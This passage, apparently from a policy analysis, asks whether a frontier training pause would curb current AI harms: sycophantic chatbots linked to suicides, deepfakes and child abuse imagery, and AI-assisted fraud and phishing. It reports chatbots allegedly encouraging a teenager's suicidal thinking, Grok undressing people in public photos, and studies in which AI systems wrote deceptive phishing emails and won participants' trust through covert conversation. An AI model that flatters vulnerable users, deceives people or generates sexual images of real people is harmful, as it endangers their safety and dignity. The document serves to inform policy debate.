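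By then families had begun to sue over longer-running harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, alleging that its chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into intense emotional dependence before his suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thinking and that the company had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

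The companies changed their products while these cases were going on. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in October it retrained ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated then that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week, or 1.2 million of about 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also reported that the retrained model, a version of GPT-5, gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in its own tests, which used difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm that the company selected.

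OpenAI took two attempts to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It first removed the model when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users objected, some of them describing the loss of a companion. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite renewed protests, when by its count only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day.

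It is hard to tell how much harm the retirement prevented, because the replacement model, the parental controls and the growth in ChatGPT's use all overlapped, and few people were still using GPT-4o by the end. The wider problem continued. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed growing harm to users, especially vulnerable ones, as a research priority. They called for better ways to measure sycophancy, and for companies to introduce new models gradually while studying their effects on mental health, much as drug developers run clinical trials.

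A frontier training pause would not have prevented the April update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained, or the return to the earlier version, which needed no training. But it might have blocked the eventual replacement, GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though it labels this figure speculative. That is well above the thresholds for the training bans proposed by MIRI and PauseAI. If either ban had been in force from the start of 2025, OpenAI would have had to repair GPT-4o or move its users to another existing model.

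The pressure on the companies came largely from courts, parents and lawmakers. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. Such laws would work the same way during a pause. They can do much less when a lonely person runs an open-weight model at home, because no company operates the service.

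### How harm can grow without new frontier training

Existing models may do more harm each year because they become cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 a year later. A scammer who expects to earn $50 from each attempt would lose money at $77 but make a profit at $6.

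Only some of this decline would continue during a pause. Faster chips and better software for running models would still cut costs. But prices also fall because developers train new models that match older ones with less computation per answer. In January 2025, for example, Epoch AI's researchers found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the price. A pause would stop developers from training the larger of these cheaper models but not the smaller ones, so prices would probably keep falling, but more slowly.

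Competition from open-weight models would also keep prices down. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but the scores and prices are public.

Better tools can also make an old model more useful, for good or harmful purposes. An agent program connects a language model to a web browser, email and other software, and keeps it working through a task step by step. One such program, OpenClaw, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenClaw doesn't contain a frontier model, and users connect it to whichever model they choose. Its developers could keep improving it during a pause without any training run.

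Giving a model more computation for each answer has a similar effect. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have improved results on hard problems by letting models reason at length before they reply. Scher and colleagues see this as a danger to their treaty, because a future method that used inference much more effectively could raise capability with little warning and without a large training run.

Post-training can add a good deal too. DeepSeek made R1 by further training an existing model, V3, to reason through problems. Scher and colleagues cite rough estimates of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, a difference of around ten times the post-training cap in the MIRI draft. The cap would therefore probably have prevented R1, while a pause that limited only new pretraining would have allowed it.

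Wider adoption is probably the most certain source of growth in harmful use. Many people and businesses have yet to use existing tools, and the companies that run models are short of capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. If a pause moved chips from training to inference, companies could serve some of the customers they now turn away or ration. Most of that extra use would be harmless, but if the harmful share stayed the same, the number of harmful uses would rise in proportion.

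Bengio and colleagues describe a steep rise in misuse incidents, especially cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. They note that many of the incidents involve open-weight models. The models were also improving over that period, so we can't tell from the rise how much misuse would have grown if the models had stayed the same.

### Whether a post-training cap would hold back repairs

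A cap on post-training is meant to stop people from turning old models into much more capable ones. Many repairs use the same methods, so a strict cap might hinder them too, depending largely on the size of the repair.

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for training as follows:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a company wants a model with 100 billion weights to respond better to users in distress, and trains it on 100,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each. One pass through these 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The company could make more than 160 passes before reaching the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, and more than 1,600 before reaching the cap.

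Some repairs take far more computation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each task and the developer's software rewards the better ones, can use as much computation as R1 needed. Other faults come from pretraining. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at that stage and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. A developer who wanted a model without some kind of dangerous knowledge would do best to filter the data and pretrain again, which the MIRI draft would forbid at the scale of the leading models.

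| Repair | Computation | Under the MIRI draft | Who gets it if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filters, age limits or account bans | No training | Allowed | Only users of services that adopt them |
| Return to an earlier version | No training | Allowed | Only those who switch back |
| Training on example conversations | Around 10^20 FLOP | Allowed without approval | Only those who install the new version |
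| Long reinforcement learning | Up to 10^24 FLOP or so | Approval needed above 10^22; banned above 10^23 | Only those who install the new version |
| Pretraining again on filtered data | Above 10^24 FLOP for a leading model | Banned | Only those who move to the new model |

The draft allows exceptions, which could cover safety evaluations, and a large repair might qualify for one. But the United States or China could veto it, and an untested way of reducing sycophancy might have to wait until it was on the list of approved techniques.

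An automatic exemption for repairs could undermine the treaty, because training that makes a model more accurate often makes it more capable in general, and a developer could describe an upgrade as a repair. Inspectors could test the model before and after the repair, and refuse the exemption if its scores on dangerous tasks rose too far. Testing would take time, so for a serious fault the developer would probably do better to add a filter or withdraw the model while it waited.

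Hendrycks's proposal mostly avoids this difficulty because it would stop only the biggest training runs. In Constantin's account, labs would spend the pause on reliability and security. This implies that staff could move from the next model to the current one, though Hendrycks did not explain how a pause would move them. A large lab could spare the engineers, and most of the repairs in the table need few chips.

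But a pause would not require a lab to use them that way. Hendrycks told the same conference that the leading labs, apart from Google, assign very few people to healthcare because their revenue comes from coding, and that some have one person or none. During a pause the labs would still compete for coding customers, and engineers could move from pretraining to building better coding tools. OpenAI and Character.AI changed their chatbots while facing lawsuits and public anger, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to subscribers when customers complained.

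## Deepfakes

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. Most of the known harm is sexual. Nude images make up about 98 per cent of deepfakes, according to an estimate by the charity Internet Matters cited in *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them.

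Making a deepfake image requires an image model that someone has already trained. A pause could limit the harm only if training that model took a very large run, or if further large runs would keep making the abuse easier.

### How an add-on file captures one person's likeness

An open image generator such as Stable Diffusion can draw a generic woman but not a particular neighbour, because it hasn't learned her face. People usually add the face with a small add-on file made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of post-training that takes little compute and learns corrections to the model's weights without changing the weights themselves.

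An image model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers. Suppose one grid, W, has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, so 9 million weights. Ordinary post-training could change all of them. LoRA instead learns two thin grids, B with 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 3,000 columns. Multiplying the two gives a correction the same size as W:

new W = W + B × A

The thin grids together hold 96,000 numbers, about 1 per cent as many as W. The add-on file contains only these grids, so it is small and easy to share. It does nothing until a user loads it alongside the base model. People use the same method to teach a model a painting style or the look of a product.

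*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that makers of these files often say 20 photographs of a person are enough, and that one video tutorial advertises a training time of 15 minutes on consumer hardware. A fast gaming card performs roughly 8 × 10^13 operations a second, so 15 minutes at full speed comes to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

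IWF analysts have seen some newer models produce a convincing likeness from a single reference picture, without an add-on file. So a pause on large training runs could affect these images only through the base models.

### The Oxford count of downloadable variants

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted tools for making deepfakes. They collected every model variant on the model-sharing site Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". A variant is an add-on file or an altered copy of a base model. Uploaders used the tag almost only for variants meant to depict real, identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these variants, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five carried a LoRA tag.

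The term "celebrity" covered many people who weren't famous. More than a thousand of the variants had Instagram tags, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Just 2,804 accounts uploaded the variants. One account posted 975, while about half posted only one. Tips from other users totaled roughly $1,500, so few uploaders can have been doing it for the money.

The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open image model, using the variants' names and descriptions on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out variants that hardly anyone downloaded. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 2,008 of those (96 per cent) depicted women. That percentage applies only to the hand-labelled set, but the full group of 34,439 looks similar, with women depicted by 97 of its hundred most downloaded variants.

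The study measures how available the tools are, not how many images people made with them. One download could lead to no images or to thousands, and Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. It is also unclear from the tags how many variants were for sexual use. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave them a reason to avoid such words. The researchers also couldn't count files that people share in private groups.

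The study's most relevant finding for a pause is when these variants appeared. The number of new "Celebrity" variants grew from late 2022 and then jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux. It reached almost 2,400 in December 2024, the last month in the study. By then, 44 per cent of new Flux add-on files on Civitai targeted identifiable people.

The Civitai figures jumped after a model release, which points to better models as a cause, and also grew between releases, which points to price and access. The timing alone doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, but Hawkins and colleagues think it probably did, because Flux produced better images and was cheap to adapt.

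### Child abuse images and the move to video

In 2025 IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of the videos made without AI.

The number of videos rose far more steeply than the total, which grew by only 14 per cent, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of still images must therefore have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Analysts told the IWF that people who make this material seemed to be moving from stills to video, though the hotline doesn't record that systematically.

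The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the totals depend partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. The baseline of 13 is also tiny and dates from a time when the tools barely worked. In early 2024, the first fully synthetic videos that analysts saw were little more than jerky sequences of images.

Other limits on the data may instead cause AI-generated items to be undercounted. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates that, so as the fakes improve, analysts probably count more of them as photographs. People also trade files over encrypted networks that the hotline can't monitor. Even so, AI-generated items are a small share of the illegal material it handles.

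The IWF thinks the many open video models that appeared in 2025 "may also have contributed". What analysts see on offenders' forums supports this. Forum members usually use open models and warn one another that the police could trace them through hosted tools. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use a hosted tool.

Synthetic abuse images can harm real people. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the faces of children the police had already identified as abuse victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has also documented free add-on files that offenders trained on images of one survivor, now in her twenties. As long as those files circulate, people can use them to make new abuse images of her.

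### How much training the new models needed

The growth in both counts depended on new training. Flux was released in August 2024, and most good open video models came out at the end of 2024 or later. A pause would have prevented that growth only if the training runs for these models were above its threshold.

Most of the companies have not published their training totals, but these can be roughly estimated with the rule of thumb for language models, which is six times the weights times the tokens. Flux has 12 billion weights and represents a one-megapixel picture as about 4,000 tokens, so training on one picture takes about 3 × 10^14 FLOP. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on about 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats. If Flux was trained on as many one-megapixel pictures, its run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure would be lower with smaller pictures and higher with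 more of them.

HPC-AI Tech reported training Open-Sora 2.0, an open video model released in March 2025, for about $200,000. Training took the equivalent of 4,160 days on a single H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 at this kind of calculation. That is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed, or 1.1 × 10^23 at the usual 30 per cent of full speed. The company reduced the computation needed by starting from the weights of an existing image model.

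Bigger video models take more compute to train. The largest version of Wan 2.1, which Alibaba released in February 2025, has 14 billion weights. A five-second clip at modest resolution comes to about 33,000 tokens, so training on one clip takes nearly 3 × 10^15 FLOP. Training on a billion clips, roughly the scale Alibaba describes, would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Also training on still pictures could double that.

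| Training job | Rough FLOP | Ban at 10^24 (MIRI draft) | Bans at 10^25 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on file for one person | Below 10^17 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 1 to 4 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval | Allowed |
| Flux | Perhaps 7 × 10^23 | Probably allowed with approval | Allowed |
| Wan 2.1, largest version | Perhaps 3 to 6 × 10^24 | Probably banned | Probably allowed |

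These estimates could be several times too high or too low. Even so, a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP from the start of 2024 would probably have stopped none of these models. The MIRI draft might have stopped only the largest open video models. Its inspectors could have refused approval for the smaller models, but they would have been looking for progress towards superintelligence and presumably wouldn't have been concerned about image generators.

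A pause that began now would come too late for any of these models, which people have already downloaded.

### Grok and the nudify apps

Hosted image tools reach many more casual users than open models do, but the companies that run them can stop the abuse much faster. At the end of December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photos on request. A user only had to reply to someone's picture and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini. Grok then posted the result publicly, and some of the people in the photos were children.

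Techdirt recounts that Musk at first treated it as a joke, replying "perfect" to a picture of his own face on a man in a bikini. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would suffer consequences. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

Grok's image model stood out because it was free and anyone on a huge social network could use it by posting a reply, not because it was unusually good at making deepfakes. In January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. A frontier training pause would not have changed the episode, and it would not have hindered either step, since neither needed a training run.

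Hosted tools also create records of misuse. Police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. xAI has begun suing users whom it accuses of bypassing its filters. Nobody could arrest or sue a person for doing the same with Flux at home unless the images turned up somewhere else.

So-called nudify apps turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude image, and some now make videos as well. The UK Safer Internet Centre found that 12 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. Blackmailers also use these images. Girls have told the Internet Watch Foundation that extortionists threatened to send faked nudes to their parents or friends.

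In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 of these apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. Apple later said it had removed 28, and Google suspended some of those on its store. The apps also rely on advertisers, payment companies and web hosts, any of which can cut them off. An app's maker can bring it back under another name, but loses customers each time.

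Model-sharing sites have similar power when they choose to use it. Civitai banned variants designed to produce photorealistic images of children and actively looked for them, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site. Civitai reported blocking about 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse images. For adults, its rule at the time covered only the sample pictures on a variant's page, not the images the variant could produce, and the site hosted tens of thousands of "Celebrity" variants. Civitai banned variants of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, and users moved many of them to Hugging Face.

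### Political fakes

There is much less evidence of harm from political deepfakes. In the best-known American case, a political consultant arranged robocalls in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million. Cloning the voice required only a commercial tool that was already on sale.

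Later that year, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that *WIRED* had collected. They judged that half had no deceptive intent, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Someone who wants to mislead voters can put a false caption on an old video, and people who already want to believe the story will pass it on.

One year's elections are weak evidence, particularly because video generators have improved so much since then. A very realistic fake released the night before a close vote could change the result, but people could already make one with generators that are public or sold commercially.

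### Laws against sharing, tools and files

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, is the main American law on sexual deepfakes. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to make those requests, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal rule (FTC, 2026).

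In September 2026 a judge in Ohio sentenced a man to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the criminal part of the Take It Down Act, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The man had harassed women with real and AI-generated sexual images and posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so the Act accounts for only part of the 15 years. The Act still mattered because Ohio has no deepfake law of its own. The Justice Department has also seized websites that published faked nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

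Enforcement of the 48-hour rule has been milder so far, and what the FTC has publicised consists mainly of letters and guidance. It wrote to the large platforms just before the deadline, and soon afterwards to 12 nudify sites that it did not name. It faulted those sites for having no way to request removal, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* puts the maximum civil penalty for a site at $53,088 per offence. In September the FTC published instructions for reporting platforms that miss the deadline.

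A removal rule also works poorly against nudify sites. These sites give the image to the user who asked for it, and the victim may never learn that it exists. By the time she can file a request, the picture is probably in a group chat. The rule covers "known identical copies", but anyone with the model can make a slightly different picture in a few seconds. Free-speech advocates also worry that people will use the 48-hour rule to take down lawful material.

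A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued a few days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts protected speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

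A district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it was signed to object. But on 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law had been in force for two months.

Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that Minnesota had drafted the ban far too broadly. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's earlier law against sharing private sexual images in 2020 because it was narrow. That law covered only images that someone intentionally shared without consent, and it exempted journalism, medicine and research. Minnesota told the appeals court that it needed the new ban because of how much child abuse material tools like Grok Imagine generate. Masnick replies that such material is already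 illegal and that the ban isn't limited to images of children. A narrower ban might fare better. xAI says that Grok already has "rigorous protections" against nudified images of real people. If so, the company should have to change little to obey a narrower ban.

Even a ban that survived in court would mainly affect companies with a business to protect. It would give hosted services a strong reason to build filters, but it would do little about anonymous uploaders in other countries and nothing about the copies of Flux on people's computers.

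Britain is unusual in targeting the add-on files themselves. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the IWF in March 2026 expected to become law within weeks, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a model designed to generate child abuse images. Having one of these files would be a crime even if the person had never generated an image with it. Police would still have to find the files, and the offence presumably wouldn't cover a general image model that someone could adapt later. Making or possessing the images was already illegal in Britain, whether or not AI produced them.

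American law is more permissive. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel ruled that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing them. After thousands of deepfakes of students and others spread through Telegram groups in 2024, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or view sexual deepfakes, whether of adults or children. More than 80 per cent of the people arrested in that crisis were teenagers, which suggests that the threat of prison had not deterred them, though the law was weaker then.

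Several European Union rules each cover part of the problem. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on notices about illegal content. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images so that software can recognise them, but this doesn't help a victim whose classmates already know the picture is fake. The IWF noted that, as of March 2026, the AI Act's list of banned practices did not explicitly include nudify apps, and generating child abuse images was not yet a crime in every member state. A proposed directive would criminalise these images and the models built to produce them, but national governments wanted an exemption for personal use.

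The IWF also wants governments to require companies to test their models before release. Britain has decided to let approved bodies, such as the IWF, run these tests, but it doesn't require companies to have them. A testing requirement would act earlier than any of the laws above. A developer who found that a new video model could produce abuse images might remove sexual material from its training data, which would make the model harder to misuse even after release. The requirement could apply to models of any size, including those a pause would allow. It would not help with models already in circulation or with developers in a country that ignored it.

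### What a pause would change

If a pause banned only training runs above 10^25 FLOP, every kind of deepfake would continue. Deepfakes would probably keep increasing, because the models people use are already public and developers could legally train better ones.

The MIRI ban at 10^24 would make little difference to still images or political fakes. It might slow the growth of child abuse video, because it would probably stop developers from training successors to the largest open video models. The size of this effect would depend on how good smaller models become and on whether the treaty's drafters exempted video generators as narrow AI. Plan A's opening stop would block new base models of every size, at least legally, so it would slow improvements in the fakes more, but only until training resumed.

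No version of the pause would reduce the harm from deepfakes. If chips freed by the pause went to inference, hosted image and video tools could get cheaper, though their owners can at least add filters.

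## Fraud and impersonation

Fraud was a large and well-organised business long before generative AI. Scammers pose as a bank, an employer, a romantic partner or a relative in trouble, and they now use AI to write and translate messages and to imitate voices and faces. A frontier training pause would limit fraud only if scammers' income depends on better models rather than on cheap, widely available tools and a supply of workers.

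### The stages of a scam

Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to fake cryptocurrency investments in 2025, more than to any other kind of fraud, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Organised crime groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked workers.

Many of the scams start as an online friendship or romance. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such scams. Workers send out "wrong number" texts and dating-app messages in bulk, ask whoever replies about their job and savings, and drop anyone with little money. They spend weeks or months building trust with the others while posing as a rich, attractive stranger. A senior colleague then takes over and steers the victim to a fake trading site, which pays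 out a few early "profits" to encourage larger deposits. One worker had heard that a copy of such a site cost a little over $200.

From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily. They used it to polish their tone, translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and draft replies from the chat history. Short face-swapped video calls were also routine. But none of them described a scam run entirely by AI. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

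| Stage | What scammers use | Would they need a new frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Web searches, small language models, targeted advertising | No |
| First contact | Bulk messages that a chatbot rewords or translates | No |
| Building trust | Workers with chatbots | Not for a week of conversation; nobody has tested months |
| Impersonation | Commercial voice cloning, face-swapping software | No |
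| Moving the money | Cryptocurrency, bank transfers, gift cards, couriers | No; AI plays little part |

### AI-written phishing against human-written phishing

A phishing email tricks the reader into clicking a link or giving up a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the email to one person.

In 2023 skilled people still wrote more effective phishing emails than language models did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of email on 112 people. Between 30 and 44 per cent clicked the link in emails that GPT wrote, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules, and 19 to 28 per cent for ordinary phishing emails.

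A year later the gap had closed, at least in a small trial. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They sent each of four groups a different kind of email. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12 per cent of recipients, emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails from 54 per cent each, and AI emails with some human help from 56 per cent. The AI system used GPT-4o to look up each person online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email.

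With about 25 people in each group, each of the higher figures could be off by 20 points either way. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the software wrote a new one for each person, so an expert who tailored every email might have done better.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found that experts did outperform AI in a far larger trial. The researchers emailed about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. AI gave no advantage with generic emails, which got clicks from 4.1 per cent of recipients when a person wrote them and 3.7 per cent when AI did. Emails tailored to the recipient got clicks from 10.0 per cent when AI tailored them and 24.2 per cent when a person did, though the researchers delivered only 99 of the human-tailored emails.

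AI's advantage was its low price. Writing 100 tailored emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The software took 45 seconds and about three cents per email, or roughly 30 cents per click. A criminal who can send ten thousand emails this way has little reason to write them by hand, even though a person would write each one better.

The trial also showed that small models can be enough. Czybik and colleagues used open-weight models that ran on a single graphics processor, and a version of Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, wrote the emails. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below even the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would ban training, so developers could train similar models during a pause. They would need approval under that draft but not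 under most others.

Older people are a common target. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked on at least one. The study included no human-written emails for comparison. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's model worked and none of the 33 from OpenAI's GPT did. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they are no evidence that the strongest model is the best at fooling people.

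### A week of messages from a chatbot

Romance scams, unlike phishing emails, depend on keeping someone's trust for weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could build that kind of trust. They asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each, without telling them that one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, about 10 (46 per cent) installed it for the AI and 4 (18 per cent) for the human. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human.

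The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers would probably have done better. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone savings. The result is still bad news because the AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which developers have long since surpassed. Much of its success probably came from ordinary software around the models that added typos, delayed replies and restarted the conversation after a silence. Scammers could build such software during a pause.

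### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. They asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips had the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

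A smaller study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), found even less difference between cloned and real voices. Its fifty listeners judged 58 per cent of clones and 62 per cent of real recordings to be human, a gap that chance could explain. Synthetic voices that weren't copies of anyone were easier to spot, with only 41 per cent judged human.

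*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used voices of that second kind to read scam scripts, and its 22 listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. But they also took most of the human recordings for AI, so the result may be due as much to how the two people read the script as to the software. Practice doesn't seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training left listeners no better at telling human speech from AI speech.

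None of these experiments played people a clone of their own child's voice. Knowing the voice should make a fake easier to spot, while panic and a bad phone line should make it harder. Either way, scammers don't need better voice models than those on sale in 2024, and at least one pause proposal would let companies keep improving voice models.

### How much of the loss comes from AI

Fraud was already growing quickly before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then took three years to double again, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. The pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom pushed up the earlier figures, so the slower growth since then doesn't prove that AI has had no effect.

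In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364 of them, about 2 per cent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of scam | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
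| Tech support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and relatives in distress | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Calls from a supposed relative in distress, the scam most often associated with voice cloning, accounted for just over $5 million of the AI losses.

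The FBI believes the AI count is too low because many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. It infers this from total investment losses of more than $8 billion, but the gap between that total and the AI count could equally mean that most of those scams involved little AI. The interviews with scam workers are better evidence for the FBI's view, because all 34 insiders used ChatGPT daily and their victims presumably didn't know.

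The use of AI in a scam doesn't show that AI caused the loss. A scammer who polishes a message with ChatGPT might have taken the same money without it. Victims of voice scams can't reliably tell whether they heard a clone, and scammers have long posed as relatives. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, people in Hong Kong describe calls from scammers posing as their sons, including one in 2016. One man and his wife both thought the voice was very like their son's. If that happened today, they might well report a clone. The FBI's count may also include complaints in which the scammer only claimed to use AI, such as complaints about fake AI trading programs.

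Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion, or 26 per cent, between 2024 and 2025. Without the losses that the FBI linked to AI, the rise would still have been about 20 per cent. AI could explain the whole increase only if true AI-linked losses were almost five times the FBI's figure and none of those scams could have succeeded without AI.

British figures show a similar pattern. Losses from payments that victims were tricked into making fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Chatbots and cheap voice cloning became widely available during those years. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell.

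Estimates from companies that sell fraud protection deserve less weight. The consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. People often quote this as a forecast of AI fraud, but the starting figure is close to the total losses from all internet crime that the FBI recorded that year.

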